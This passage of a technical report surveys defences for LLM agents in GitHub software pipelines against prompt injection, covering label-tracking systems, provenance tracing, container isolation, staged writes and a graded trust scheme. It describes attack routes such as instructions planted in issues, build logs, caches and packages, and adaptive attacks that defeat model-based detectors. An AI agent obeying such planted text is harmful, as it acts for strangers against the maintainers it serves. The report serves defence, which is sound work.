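This comes close to what the maintainers wanted from their labelling agent. The stranger's text can affect which label the issue gets, but it can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads the text. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, credit CaMeL with fully enforcing that every action follows from the user's instructions and that data reaches only the destinations the policies permit. The control over data depends on how good the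 policies are, and someone has to write them for each tool.

A fixed plan can still contain a harmful value. For example, if the maintainer asks the agent to add the package that an issue recommends, the plan is what the maintainer wanted, but a stranger chose the package. In CaMeL, each tool's policy handles this case. Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, instead applies the minimum rule to every step.

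SPA's planner writes the whole plan in a small language with six kinds of step. Before any tool runs, a checker works out the level of every value in the plan. SPA rejects a plan that passes a level 0 value from the issue to the tool that adds packages, which requires level 2. It doesn't let the planner try again, because repeated attempts might help an attacker.

The checker also covers decisions that copy no text. Suppose the plan is to publish a release if a comment reports a security problem. None of the comment's words reach the publishing tool, but the comment decides whether the tool runs. SPA therefore includes the condition in the level of each step that depends on it:

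I(step) = min(I(inputs), I(conditions that led to the step))

SPA keeps these labels between requests. When it stores a result, later planners receive a description of it but not its contents. If a plan retrieves the contents, they keep their original label. In GitHub's scheme, a triage agent's summary of a stranger's issue could rise to `approved` because a recognised bot had posted it. Under SPA's rule, the summary would keep the issue's level no matter how many agents had rewritten it.

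### Hiding text from an agent that has to adapt

An agent looking for the cause of a bug can't plan all its steps in advance, because what it finds in one file determines which file it should open next. FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), lets the planner choose each step based on what it has read so far. It keeps one label for the whole conversation and a separate label for each stored value.

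When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the result's label with the conversation's. If adding the result would leave the conversation's label unchanged, FIDES gives the planner the full result. Otherwise, it stores the result in a variable and gives the planner only a reference to it. In the forty-item example, the planner would read all 39 files and the comment would stay in a variable, so the conversation would remain at level 3.

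The planner can pass the variable to a tool, and FIDES then checks the variable's own label against the tool's policy. The planner can also have an isolated model inspect the contents and return an answer in a fixed format. According to the FIDES researchers, hiding only the results that would change the label of the planner's context is as secure as hiding all of them, and it lets the planner see more information.

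Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes two integrity labels, trusted and untrusted, and two secrecy labels, public and private. The date library's maintainers would have to decide whether a past contributor counts as trusted or untrusted.

Zhou and colleagues take a similar approach in ELBA, which makes the agent write its actions as Haskell programs. A main agent can send a second agent to read untrusted text, which lowers only the second agent's label. Unlike CaMeL's reading model, the second agent can use tools, as long as its lowered label permits each call. The main agent receives a sealed result that it can pass on without opening.

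### Recovering from a refusal

These designs reduce refusals, but an agent that meets one may be unable to continue. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that reading more cannot fix a refusal caused by low trust, because another input can only lower the minimum trust level or leave it unchanged. The system therefore responds to a refused call with a list of permitted ways to proceed.

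APPA checks each call against the label the agent would have after the call. This matters for tools that read and send in one call. One of the researchers' test tools reads a confidential ledger and emails it to someone outside the company. If APPA checked only the agent's label before the call, it would approve the email and detect the confidential data only after the email had been sent. APPA also checks what the tool returns before the model sees it, in case the tool's description was wrong.

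When the agent needs only a few facts from an untrusted text, APPA can open a child branch, a temporary copy of the agent with the same history and label. For the date library, the main agent would first define a form with fields for issue number, severity and affected component, each limited to fixed options. The child would read the stranger's issue, drop to level 0, fill in the form and end. If the maintainers' policy accepts the form as trusted, the main agent gets the three answers and keeps its own level.

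The form blocks free text, so it can't carry a planted sentence back to the main agent. The answers can still be false, and a stranger might get "critical" into the severity field. Ending the branch also doesn't undo anything the child did outside the conversation, such as posting a comment.

#### Endorsement as an exception

Accepting the form as trusted is an endorsement, a deliberate exception to the minimum rule. Without such exceptions, nothing from an outsider could ever contribute to a protected action in a label system. But an exception becomes more dangerous the more it covers. For example, an approval label on GitHub endorses a whole issue for every agent that reads it later.

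APPA can ask a person, a fixed rule or another model to approve a refused call. The approval covers the exact call, including its arguments, and works only once. It doesn't raise the agent's level, so the next protected call needs its own approval. For example, a maintainer could let the agent open one particular pull request without letting it change the release workflow.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) narrows the exceptions further. Its system, CXI, checks where the authority for each part of the model's proposed action came from, rather than lowering the level of the whole context. For example, if a build log names the file that failed, the name may fill the field for the file to edit once a trusted program has confirmed that it is a valid path in the repository. The log can't fill the field that records approval or determine which tool is used.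 The agent may also quote the log in a comment, where it counts only as data.

Santos-Grueiro writes the rule like this, where W is text an attacker could have written, X is a protected field and D is a value that a trusted program has checked for that one field:

W ↛ X unless W → D → X

CXI separately checks whether the action is allowed at all, so a retry request in a log can't trigger a second deployment. For code, it also checks the exact change against a particular version of the repository. That would make the leap-year fix possible even though the patch depends on a stranger's report. A trusted program can confirm that the patch changes only the parser and its tests, and CXI applies only the patch that passed. Someone still has to judge whether the fix is correct.

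### What the tests measured

The researchers tested these systems on different tasks, models and attacks, so the figures below can't be used to rank them. AgentDojo, the most common benchmark, covers office work, the messaging service Slack, travel and banking. AgentThreatBench tests attacks on an agent's memory, its autonomy and the data it holds. Bench-Corp, which the APPA researchers wrote, has 20 longer corporate tasks.

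| System and test | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL on AgentDojo | 0.3% | 28.1% | No defence: 50.4% of attacks, 63.2% of tasks |
| SPA on AgentDojo | 0.0% | 29.0% | Same planner without labels: 0.4% of attacks, 53.0% of tasks |
| SPA on AgentDojo tasks split over several requests | 0.2% | 35.3% | Same planner without labels: 0.3% of attacks, 62.5% of tasks |
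| FIDES, two configurations, on AgentThreatBench | 0% to 30.8% | 24.2% to 74.2% | APPA, same test |
| APPA on AgentThreatBench | 0% | 64.2% to 76.7% | FIDES, same test |
| FIDES, two configurations, on Bench-Corp | 26% to 35% | 36% to 46% | Permissive policies: 30.0% to 39.5% of attacks, 90.0% to 92.5% of tasks |
| APPA on Bench-Corp | 0% | 87% to 91% | Same permissive policies |

The CaMeL figures are for Gemini 2.5 Flash, no longer a current model, and come from *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks. AutoDojo's own attacks succeeded 34.7% of the time with no defence and 0.3% against CaMeL.

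SPA's results show that the minimum rule can prevent an agent from completing many tasks. Planning before reading had already reduced successful attacks to four in 949 runs. Adding the labels stopped those four but cut the share of completed tasks from 53% to 29%, mostly because the checker rejected about 53% of all runs. Many ordinary tasks need a fact from an outside source in a protected action. Girrens and Wang used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, and a stronger one might complete more tasks, but it would still need the same outside facts. They also note that their attacks barely tested cases where an agent stores an attacker's value and uses it later, which is where SPA's labels should help most.

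APPA recovered most of that lost work in its own tests. No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its three models, it completed 88% of the Bench-Corp tasks. This fell to 56.5% without child branches and to 35% without the list of ways forward, so the recovery steps explain much of the result. However, the 1,320 runs repeat only 44 tasks, 20 of which the researchers designed themselves.

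The FIDES figures reflect its settings more than FIDES itself. Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the policies for both configurations, and those policies omitted several of the rules that Bench-Corp tests, such as sending a message exactly once or only to a particular recipient. One configuration also left the path from the agent's memory to the user unchecked. Policies that covered these cases might have produced much better results.

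#### Testing with a model that has already been deceived

AgentDojo's attacks are now too easy to resist for the benchmark to distinguish between defences. Kravchenko and colleagues left it out because the leading models resist its attacks without help. Zhou and colleagues found that four recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI resisted all 105 attacks in its Slack tasks, even with the policies switched off.

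Zhou and colleagues then assumed that the attack had worked on the model. Whenever an agent read text containing a planted instruction, they replaced the agent's task with that text so that it would carry out the attacker's request. They ran this test on ELBA 735 times for each model. No attacks succeeded with policies, compared with up to 42% without them, depending on the model.

This is stronger evidence than a low attack rate on AgentDojo, because the protection did not depend on the model detecting an attack. The loss in completed tasks was similar to SPA's. The agents completed 67% to 76% of their tasks without policies and 40% to 48% with them. In a separate comparison without forced attacks, ELBA completed roughly twice as many Slack tasks as CaMeL when both had their policies on.

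CXI's main test is the closest to a software pipeline. In 400 tasks on sandboxed repositories, the agents completed 231 safely, and no unauthorised field, change or action got through. Another 73 failed because CXI couldn't parse the model's output, and 61 because the proposed change wasn't authorised. In the remaining 35, CXI allowed the change, but it didn't complete the task.

### Reconstructing influence after the run

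Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint, which examines the record of a finished run and tries to identify which outside texts actually influenced a sensitive action. Because it doesn't prevent anything, a mistake leads to a wrong report rather than a successful attack, so it can be more selective than the minimum rule.

NeuroTaint builds a graph of the run that connects each text to the tool calls and memory entries that followed it. For each sensitive action, it then looks for traces of the earlier texts, first exact copies, then partial overlaps and similar meanings. If it finds none, it asks a language model whether the agent would have taken the same action with a neutral placeholder in place of the text. This check could catch the comment that led the date library's agent to skip a test. But this model also reads the original text, so an attacker could try to mislead it too.

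Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios of their own, half of which involved real influence. It found 187 of the 200 real cases and raised 16 false alarms, for a precision of 92.1% and a recall of 93.5%. Most of the misses involved text that the agent had reworded several times or retrieved from memory. Most of the false alarms came from actions that only shared a topic with the text, or that the model could have based on its general knowledge.

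On the same scenarios, FIDES had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.522, against 0.928 for NeuroTaint. The comparison is not quite fair, because FIDES is meant to block risky paths, not to prove that a text had an effect. FIDES also reported nothing in four of the 20 agent frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and may be due to how the researchers connected it.

NeuroTaint's main results are for agents running on GPT-4.1 mini. Its recall fell to 54.7% when the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, partly because a stronger model often refuses to act on planted text. The influence then never reaches the sensitive action, but the benchmark still counts the scenario as a miss. The recall figure doesn't separate these refusals from real detection failures.

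Even at the better figures, NeuroTaint would raise many false alarms in a pipeline where attacks are rare. Suppose strangers' text influenced a sensitive action in ten of the date library's next thousand runs. At the rates in the main test, NeuroTaint would flag about nine of those ten, along with about 79 harmless runs. The real number of false alarms could be lower, since the researchers made some of their harmless scenarios deliberately confusing. After a known attack, the maintainers could instead start from the malicious issue and use NeuroTaint to examine only the runs that had read it.

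Checks of this kind may eventually make prevention more precise. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests measuring how removing or altering an input changes an agent's actions, then labeling the output only for the inputs that mattered. A preventive system would have to do this before each action, and an attacker could evade it by making an input's influence look negligible.

### Where label tracking falls short

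An agent can't plan before reading when the plan depends on the text. If a maintainer asks the agent to follow the migration guide linked in an issue, no planner can write the steps without opening the guide. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats following such text as part of an agent's value, because people want agents that can learn an unfamiliar interface from its documentation and act on what they learn. Qu and colleagues would count the guide's steps as authorised if the user has explicitly told the agent to follow it, but only within that task.

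Untrusted text can also mislead an agent without giving it any instruction. Qu and colleagues call the missing protection judgment integrity. If J(q, d) is the agent's decision on request q after reading the text d, then adding an irrelevant passage δ should make no difference:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

Their example is a paper that describes itself as widely admired and so gets a better review. They find that CaMeL offers no protection here, because the reviewing agent uses only permitted tools and sends data only to permitted places. Some attacks in GitInject similarly made an agent overlook a security flaw. A label could mark the resulting review as untrusted, but it couldn't restore the missing warning about the flaw.

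All these systems also start from labels and policies that someone else supplied. If a pipeline adopted GitHub's levels, an outsider's description of a merged pull request would wrongly enter at level 3, and the minimum rule would preserve that mistake through every later step. Policies are easy to get wrong too. Santos-Grueiro's first audit of the policies for 24 kinds of action found 18 problems, nine of them serious, including policies that accepted approvals written in ordinary prose. APPA marks the output of an unlabelled tool as unknown and blocks it when a protected action depends on it, which is safer than guessing but causes more refusals.

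Each refusal may lead to a request for approval, and people who receive many requests stop reading them closely. Requiring a separate approval for each call makes this worse because it gives the date library's two maintainers far more to read, though a single approval for an entire issue exposes the project to more risk. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge this approval fatigue but leave studying it to future work. They mention one partial answer, a system called Prudentia that shows the agent the labels and policies so that it can choose steps that need fewer approvals.

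None of these systems has a published test in a live software pipeline. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, but its tests also use an adaptation of AgentDojo. In their survey of agent provenance, Wang and colleagues list 25 entries for benchmarks and datasets and find none that tests the complete chain from an original source to an agent's final action. Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulations with real runs on GitHub and found the simulations a poor substitute.

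## How much isolation does each kind of agent job need?

The date library's maintainers can't count on stopping every harmful text before their agent reads it, or on tracing the text's influence afterwards. Isolation limits the damage by restricting what a deceived agent can reach. GitHub designs Agentic Workflows assuming that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, and will misuse any channels it has.

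All the programs in an ordinary GitHub Actions job share one machine and one level of trust, so an agent that can run shell commands can search files, settings, logs and other programs' memory for credentials. GitHub's design for agent jobs puts several barriers around the agent, and each has gaps that another must cover.

### What the agent can reach

The agent's job gets a read-only token, so even if a stranger completely deceives the agent through an issue, the agent can't use that token to push code, edit an issue or apply a label. In strict mode, GitHub's compiler rejects workflows that request write permission. OWASP similarly recommends starting any workflow with no permissions, then granting each job only the ones it needs.

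A read-only token still exposes everything it can read, which in a private repository may include unreleased security fixes. It also doesn't prevent writes that use another credential, such as the one the runner used to save TanStack's poisoned cache.

GitHub keeps secrets outside the agent's container, the closed-off environment where the agent runs. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes three trusted containers beside it: a firewall, a proxy that holds the model key and passes the agent's requests to the model's provider, and a gateway that holds the tool credentials and connects the agent to its tools. Under this design, the agent in Daelman's Gemini CLI test would have had no key or token to copy into the issue.

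An agent can still use a credential that is hidden from it. GitHub warns against relying on the proxy to check which program in the agent's container is calling it, so a stranger's code running there might spend the project's money on the model without learning the key. In GitLost, the agent read a private file using access the researchers had given it, and hiding the token would not have prevented that.

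A coding agent needs compilers, scripts and the project's files, so a completely sealed container would be of little use to it. GitHub therefore lets the agent see much of the runner's disk, mostly read-only, and covers selected folders with empty ones. The home and temporary folders remain writable, so maintainers should make sure no earlier step leaves a credential in either. The containers also share one machine, and GitHub acknowledges that the other protections may fail if an attacker breaks the software that separates the containers.

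The firewall allows web traffic only to listed domains. This stops a deceived agent from uploading what it has read to an attacker's server, or fetching a program from one. It doesn't stop misuse of a listed domain. If the date library's agent needs PyPI to install packages for its tests, it can also install a malicious one. GitHub uses the same list to remove links to other domains from issues and comments before the agent receives them, so each domain the maintainers add is also one that a stranger can link the agent to. The firewall also doesn't cover the agent's legitimate output, since the agent can reveal private data in a public comment without connecting to a forbidden domain.

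### What survives the run

A disposable runner is a machine that the service destroys after one job, so an attacker can't leave a program on it for the next job. GitHub's own machines work this way, but a company that supplies its own machines may reuse them. OWASP advises against using company-supplied machines for public repositories, because anyone who opens a pull request might get code to run on them.

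A fresh machine does not protect against what happens during the job, or against harmful files that the next job restores from a cache. An agent that reads strangers' text should therefore never share a cache with a release job. OWASP recommends that release jobs use no cache at all, which makes releases slower but prevents cache poisoning.

Separate caches don't protect the agent from its own earlier runs. In GitHub's published sequence, the agent's job restores a cache before the agent starts and saves it before any other job checks the agent's output. A planted instruction in that cache could reach the next run even if GitHub blocked everything else the agent produced. A job that reads strangers' text is safer without a cache, though some jobs need one to keep data between runs.

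### Staged writes

An agent with a read-only token can't label an issue, so GitHub has another job do it. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, sets out rules for the component that sits between the agent and the jobs with write permission. A label on one of the date library's issues would go through these steps:

1. The agent asks to add the label "bug" to issue 41. The component saves the request in a file and changes nothing on GitHub.
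2. When the agent has finished, the workflow removes any secret values it recognises from the saved files.
3. A detection job examines the request, along with any code the agent wrote, and passes or fails the run.
4. If the run passes, a job that can write to issues but not to code applies the label.

The maintainers declare in advance which kinds of write they allow, and how many of each. A workflow that allows only labels has no job that could push code, whatever the agent requests. Another might allow up to three pull requests per run, which would stop a deceived agent from flooding the project with them. These limits don't depend on a model's judgement, but they can't catch a wrong label or a review that missed a flaw. The search for secrets looks only for exact values and could miss an encoded password, so keeping secrets away from the agent is the better protection.

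The detection job covers some risks that fixed limits can't. GitHub's *Threat Detection* explains that the job looks for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. By default, it uses the same AI engine as the agent, with different instructions. It has no write permission, but it reads the agent's output and the original prompt, so text written by a stranger may reach it too.

A model probably can't catch planted instructions reliably. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) summarises an October 2025 study in which 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. In the original evaluations, almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences. When the researchers used automated attacks that adapted to each defence, between 71% and 100% succeeded. GitHub's detector wasn't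 among the 12, and models have improved since, but an attacker can adapt to that detector in the same way. Maintainers can add conventional scanners to the detection job, which will at least give consistent results for the patterns they are built to detect.

### When a privileged job trusts an unprivileged one

Projects split their workflows this way before they had agents. An unprivileged workflow tests a stranger's pull request without access to secrets and saves the results in a file. A privileged workflow then reads the file and posts the results. TanStack moved to this kind of setup after its attack.

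The division fails if the privileged workflow trusts the file's contents. OWASP warns that an outsider can change the unprivileged workflow through the pull request, and so control whatever it saves. If the privileged workflow runs a script from the saved files, the outsider's code gets access to the secrets. If the date library's test workflow saves the pull request's number with its results, an outsider could also substitute another number, and the privileged workflow would report success on someone else's pull request.

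To avoid this, the privileged workflow should get the number from GitHub, accept other values only in a fixed format, and never execute a saved file. OWASP recommends avoiding the `workflow_run` trigger altogether and having one workflow call another as a component. The danger is greater if the privileged workflow contains an agent, because the agent could treat any sentence in the saved results as an instruction.

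GitHub's staged writes are sounder because the agent can't edit the jobs that follow it, and those jobs perform only the operations the maintainers have declared. A staged pull request still needs care because it contains code that a later workflow may run.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

These measures leave open which kinds of access a single agent may combine. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, considers an agent vulnerable to data theft if it reads untrusted content, can see private data and can communicate externally. Willison recommends removing one of the three, and dismisses products that claim to catch 95% of attacks because an attacker can keep trying.

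Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to other kinds of harm. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, Meta requires supervision, such as a person's approval.

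In one possible job, the date library's agent reads each new issue and can only post a comment in reply. If its token gives access only to the public repository and its container holds no secrets, the job involves untrusted content (A) and external communication (C) but no private data (B), so it passes both Willison's test and Meta's. If the maintainers let the agent read their private repository of security fixes, the job fails both tests, even though the agent can still only comment. GitLost's workflow had this combination, and applying either test would have revealed the danger.

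The version that passes can still do harm. A stranger's issue might lead the agent to recommend a malicious package as a fix, in a comment from the project's own bot. Willison objected for this reason to Meta's diagram, which described the combination of A and C as "safe", and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B should be able to change only things that don't matter.

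On that reading, the maintainers can't classify the comment-only job until they know what its comments can trigger. If a comment from the bot can start a release workflow, the agent has indirect access to a sensitive system. Cline's triage job had a similar hidden connection through its shared cache, so a maintainer who checked only the token might have concluded that the job lacked B.

Meta applies its rule to one session at a time, so two sessions may each appear to comply even if one passes a summary of a stranger's issue to an agent with publishing rights in the other. Meta advises developers to break the whole path from A through B to C, which in a pipeline requires tracing the path across jobs.

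### A graded scheme

Both rules divide inputs into trusted and untrusted, but GitHub's more detailed records show what each author may do in the project. The scheme below uses that information. It is this report's own combination of the Rule of Two, integrity levels and the minimum rule, and nobody has tested it in a working pipeline.

One axis is the least trusted input that can reach the agent. The other is the greatest authority the run can reach, directly or through any later job that uses its output. A run may do no more than the author of its least trusted input could do, unless an independent check intervenes:

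Reach(run) ≤ min(Rights(x₁), Rights(x₂), …, Rights(xₙ))

Rights(x) is what the author of input x may do in the project. If maintainers have reviewed that exact text for the purpose at hand, their rights replace the author's.

Suppose the date library requires both maintainers to agree before anyone changes the default branch or publishes a release. The rule then gives these results:

| Least trusted input | Comment or propose a change | Label issues | Change the default branch | Publish a release |
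|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's text or code | Allowed | Needs a check | Needs a check | Needs a check |
| One maintainer's text | Allowed | Allowed | Needs a check | Needs a check |
| Text both maintainers reviewed for this use | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The rule is meant to prevent what security engineers call a confused deputy. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes this as a low-privileged user manipulating a high-privileged agent to do what the user couldn't do directly. Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote that guidance with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

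The rule covers reading as well as writing. A stranger can't open the date library's private repository, so an agent that has read a stranger's issue shouldn't be able to either. Strictly applied, the rule would also forbid the agent from running, because a stranger has no right to spend the project's money on a model. A fixed cap on each run's cost is a reasonable check on that spending. The rule also treats a comment from the project's bot like a comment from a stranger, although readers may trust the bot more. The bot's comments should therefore include a notice that no maintainer has reviewed them.

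A check is independent if the text that might have deceived the agent can't also influence the check's result. A fixed program that accepts only certain labels meets this standard. A second model that reads the same issue may still be a useful extra check, but it isn't independent.

#### When a person's approval counts

A person's approval is an independent check only if they see exactly what the agent will receive or do, and the pipeline then uses that version. If a maintainer's comment starts the workflow, an outsider may add a commit after the comment but before the workflow fetches the code. OWASP recommends that the maintainer include the reviewed commit's hash in the comment, so that the workflow fetches only that commit.

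OWASP also suggests using a label as the approval, on the grounds that only people with write permission can apply one. A labelling agent breaks that assumption if it can apply the approval label.

Projects can require a maintainer's approval before an outsider's pull request starts a run. Some apply this only to first-time contributors, but OWASP warns that an attacker could submit a harmless typo fix first and send malicious code later. It recommends requiring approval for every outside contributor.

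The system's designers or operators should decide when the agent must ask for approval, as ASD's ACSC advises. If the agent decided, a stranger's text could convince it that its next step was too minor to need approval. Meta warns that people may confirm a request without reading it, so the date library's two maintainers should require approval for only a few actions, those where a mistake would be serious.

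### Labelling issues

The labelling agent has to read text from strangers, who can't apply labels themselves, so the rule requires a check on the agent's output. A short program is enough if it takes the issue number from GitHub's record of the event, not from the model's answer, and accepts only labels from a fixed list. The list should exclude any label that starts another workflow or counts as approval. At worst, a stranger can then cause a wrong label, which a maintainer can correct.

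For provenance, the pipeline needs to record only the issue's number, the account that posted it and a hash of the text the model received. These details will help the maintainers find every affected run after an attack, but they won't show whether the report was written in good faith. Nobody needs to approve the issue before the model receives it. The maintainers have to set any integrity filter to `none` so that reports like the one about 29 February reach the model.

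A job that only labels text can use a model without tools, as OpenAI concluded for its own repository. It needs no shell or cache, and no network access except to the model's provider. The workflow should limit the length of the text to control the cost.

The maintainers lose little, although the model can't run the reporter's example to confirm the bug and a person still has to apply the labels that have consequences. The workflow could also give the model other public issues so that it can spot duplicates, since strangers' text would still be its least trusted input.

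### Reviewing an outsider's pull request

An outsider can comment on their own pull request, so the rule lets an agent that has read the proposal comment on it too. The risk is that a maintainer relies on the agent's comment. An instruction planted in the proposal can make the agent overlook a flaw, and none of the isolation measures prevents that. The agent's review therefore can't count towards the approvals a change needs before merging, and both maintainers have to read the code themselves.

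When an agent reviews an outsider's proposed change, the pipeline should record the hash of the commit the agent reviewed and discard the review if the outsider changes the proposal. The agent should get its instructions from the default branch and treat the outsider's files as data. Its token must be read-only, its model key must stay outside its container, and its only output must be a staged comment. If the maintainers want to run the outsider's tests, a separate job without secrets should run them. Neither job should save files that a release job could restore.

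GitHub's default is stricter. Its *Security Best Practices* explains that in Agentic Workflows, workflows triggered by pull requests ignore those from forks unless the maintainers allow them. That would rule out almost every review the date library's maintainers want. They could allow forks and approve each run by commit, which would also control the cost. If the isolation is sound, approval before the run is less important than approval before the merge.

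The agent will save less time than the maintainers may have hoped. They can check any flaw it points out, so its criticism is useful whoever influenced it. But they still have to do their own review when it finds nothing wrong. The agent also can't run the code to test a suspected flaw, or push a correction to the outsider's branch.

### Repairing a failed build

Suppose the date library's tests fail overnight on the default branch, and an agent tries to fix them. Both maintainers have reviewed the code, but the build log contains messages from third-party packages. An attacker who controlled one of those packages could put an instruction in a warning. The log therefore has the same rank as a stranger's text, so the agent may propose a change but not merge one.

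The workflow should start only after failures on the default branch, since the log of a failed pull request may contain anything its author wants. As evidence, the maintainers need the failing commit, the versions of the packages the build installed, and hashes of the log and the agent's patch. The agent needs a container with no secrets, no shared cache, and network access only to its model and PyPI. A malicious package could still run in that container, but it would have little to steal.

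The agent's output should be a single staged pull request. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* describes an option that creates an issue to request review if the agent modifies a protected file. The date library should protect its workflow files, dependency list and instruction files.

The tests on that pull request could undo much of this isolation. GitHub withholds secrets from a fork's tests, but the agent's branch is in the project's own repository, where tests may receive them. If the maintainers use GitHub's optional token to start the tests automatically, and those tests use secrets, code influenced by a stranger's log message could run with credentials before anyone has read it. The maintainers should remove the secrets from the tests or read the patch before the tests start. Both maintainers must then approve the exact commit before merging it.

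This means the agent can't repair the build unattended. It can propose a fix overnight, but the build stays broken until the maintainers review it. The agent also can't reproduce a failure that occurs only when a secret is present. Workflows and dependencies are often what broke the build, and fixes to them need the closest review.

Meta would allow more autonomy for an internal coding agent that has B and C but reads no untrusted input. It suggests filtering everything the agent reads by author and letting people admit material that the filter wrongly excluded. A company that writes most of its own code might manage this. An agent working on the date library would have to exclude messages from outside packages, even though the error may be there.

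### Publishing a release

A bad release reaches thousands of programs, and the maintainers may not be able to withdraw it quickly. Under the rule, a run that can publish may read only what both maintainers have reviewed for that purpose. An agent could work within that limit, but there is little reason to use one, since a fixed script can build and upload a package.

An agent can still help beforehand by drafting the release notes. Its sources will include titles and descriptions that outsiders wrote, so the draft counts as outsider text until both maintainers have read it. The release job should treat the approved notes as data and never give them to another agent as instructions.

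The job should start on a fresh machine, use no cache and fetch the exact commit both maintainers approved. One part of the workflow can build the package without permission to publish it. Another can receive the package, compare its hash with the approved one and upload it without running any of its code. Only the second part needs the identity token for PyPI. The evidence should include the commit's review record and the build's provenance, which the maintainers can check before they approve the upload.

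OWASP recommends that projects name the people who must approve a publication before the job can start. The date library would require approval from both maintainers. This delays every release, and an urgent security fix might have to wait for a maintainer who is on holiday. The maintainers could let a third person approve releases, but they would be trusting one more account. An agent could also no longer diagnose and retry a failed release by itself, although it could investigate the log in a separate job.

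### Official guidance

OWASP's advice is the most specific to GitHub pipelines, but its section on AI assistants is short. It warns about workflows that outsiders can trigger and that hold secrets or a token with write access, and it recommends giving the assistant as few tools as possible. It doesn't rank inputs by author.

Joint guidance from Australia and its partners, announced in May by the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026), recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. These would include labelling issues but not publishing. The guidance also supports much of the isolation described here, including minimal permissions, short-lived credentials, separate roles for agents that read and agents that act, and human approval for actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse.

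The graded scheme departs from that guidance in two places. ASD's ACSC recommends approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and adds a person only when the stakes are high. Agents that have all read the same stranger's text may make the same mistake, so the scheme doesn't count their agreement as an independent check. ASD's ACSC also recommends that agents consider how trustworthy their data sources are. That is sensible, but the pipeline should enforce the limit before the model has to judge a source. The guidance mentions SLSA only as a general framework for secure development, not as a way to control what an agent reads.

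NIST, the US standards institute, has offered less so far. A September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so NIST's recent titles use that term. In *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, NIST plans sets of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents, but the only outline available covers predictive AI. In a January request for information, NIST (2026) listed minimal permissions and agent designs that use trusted models among the protections organisations had begun to adopt.

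NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary directed, which excludes cases where an agent follows a stranger's planted instruction. The date library could still use the document's advice to verify and strengthen containment before letting an agent resume work.
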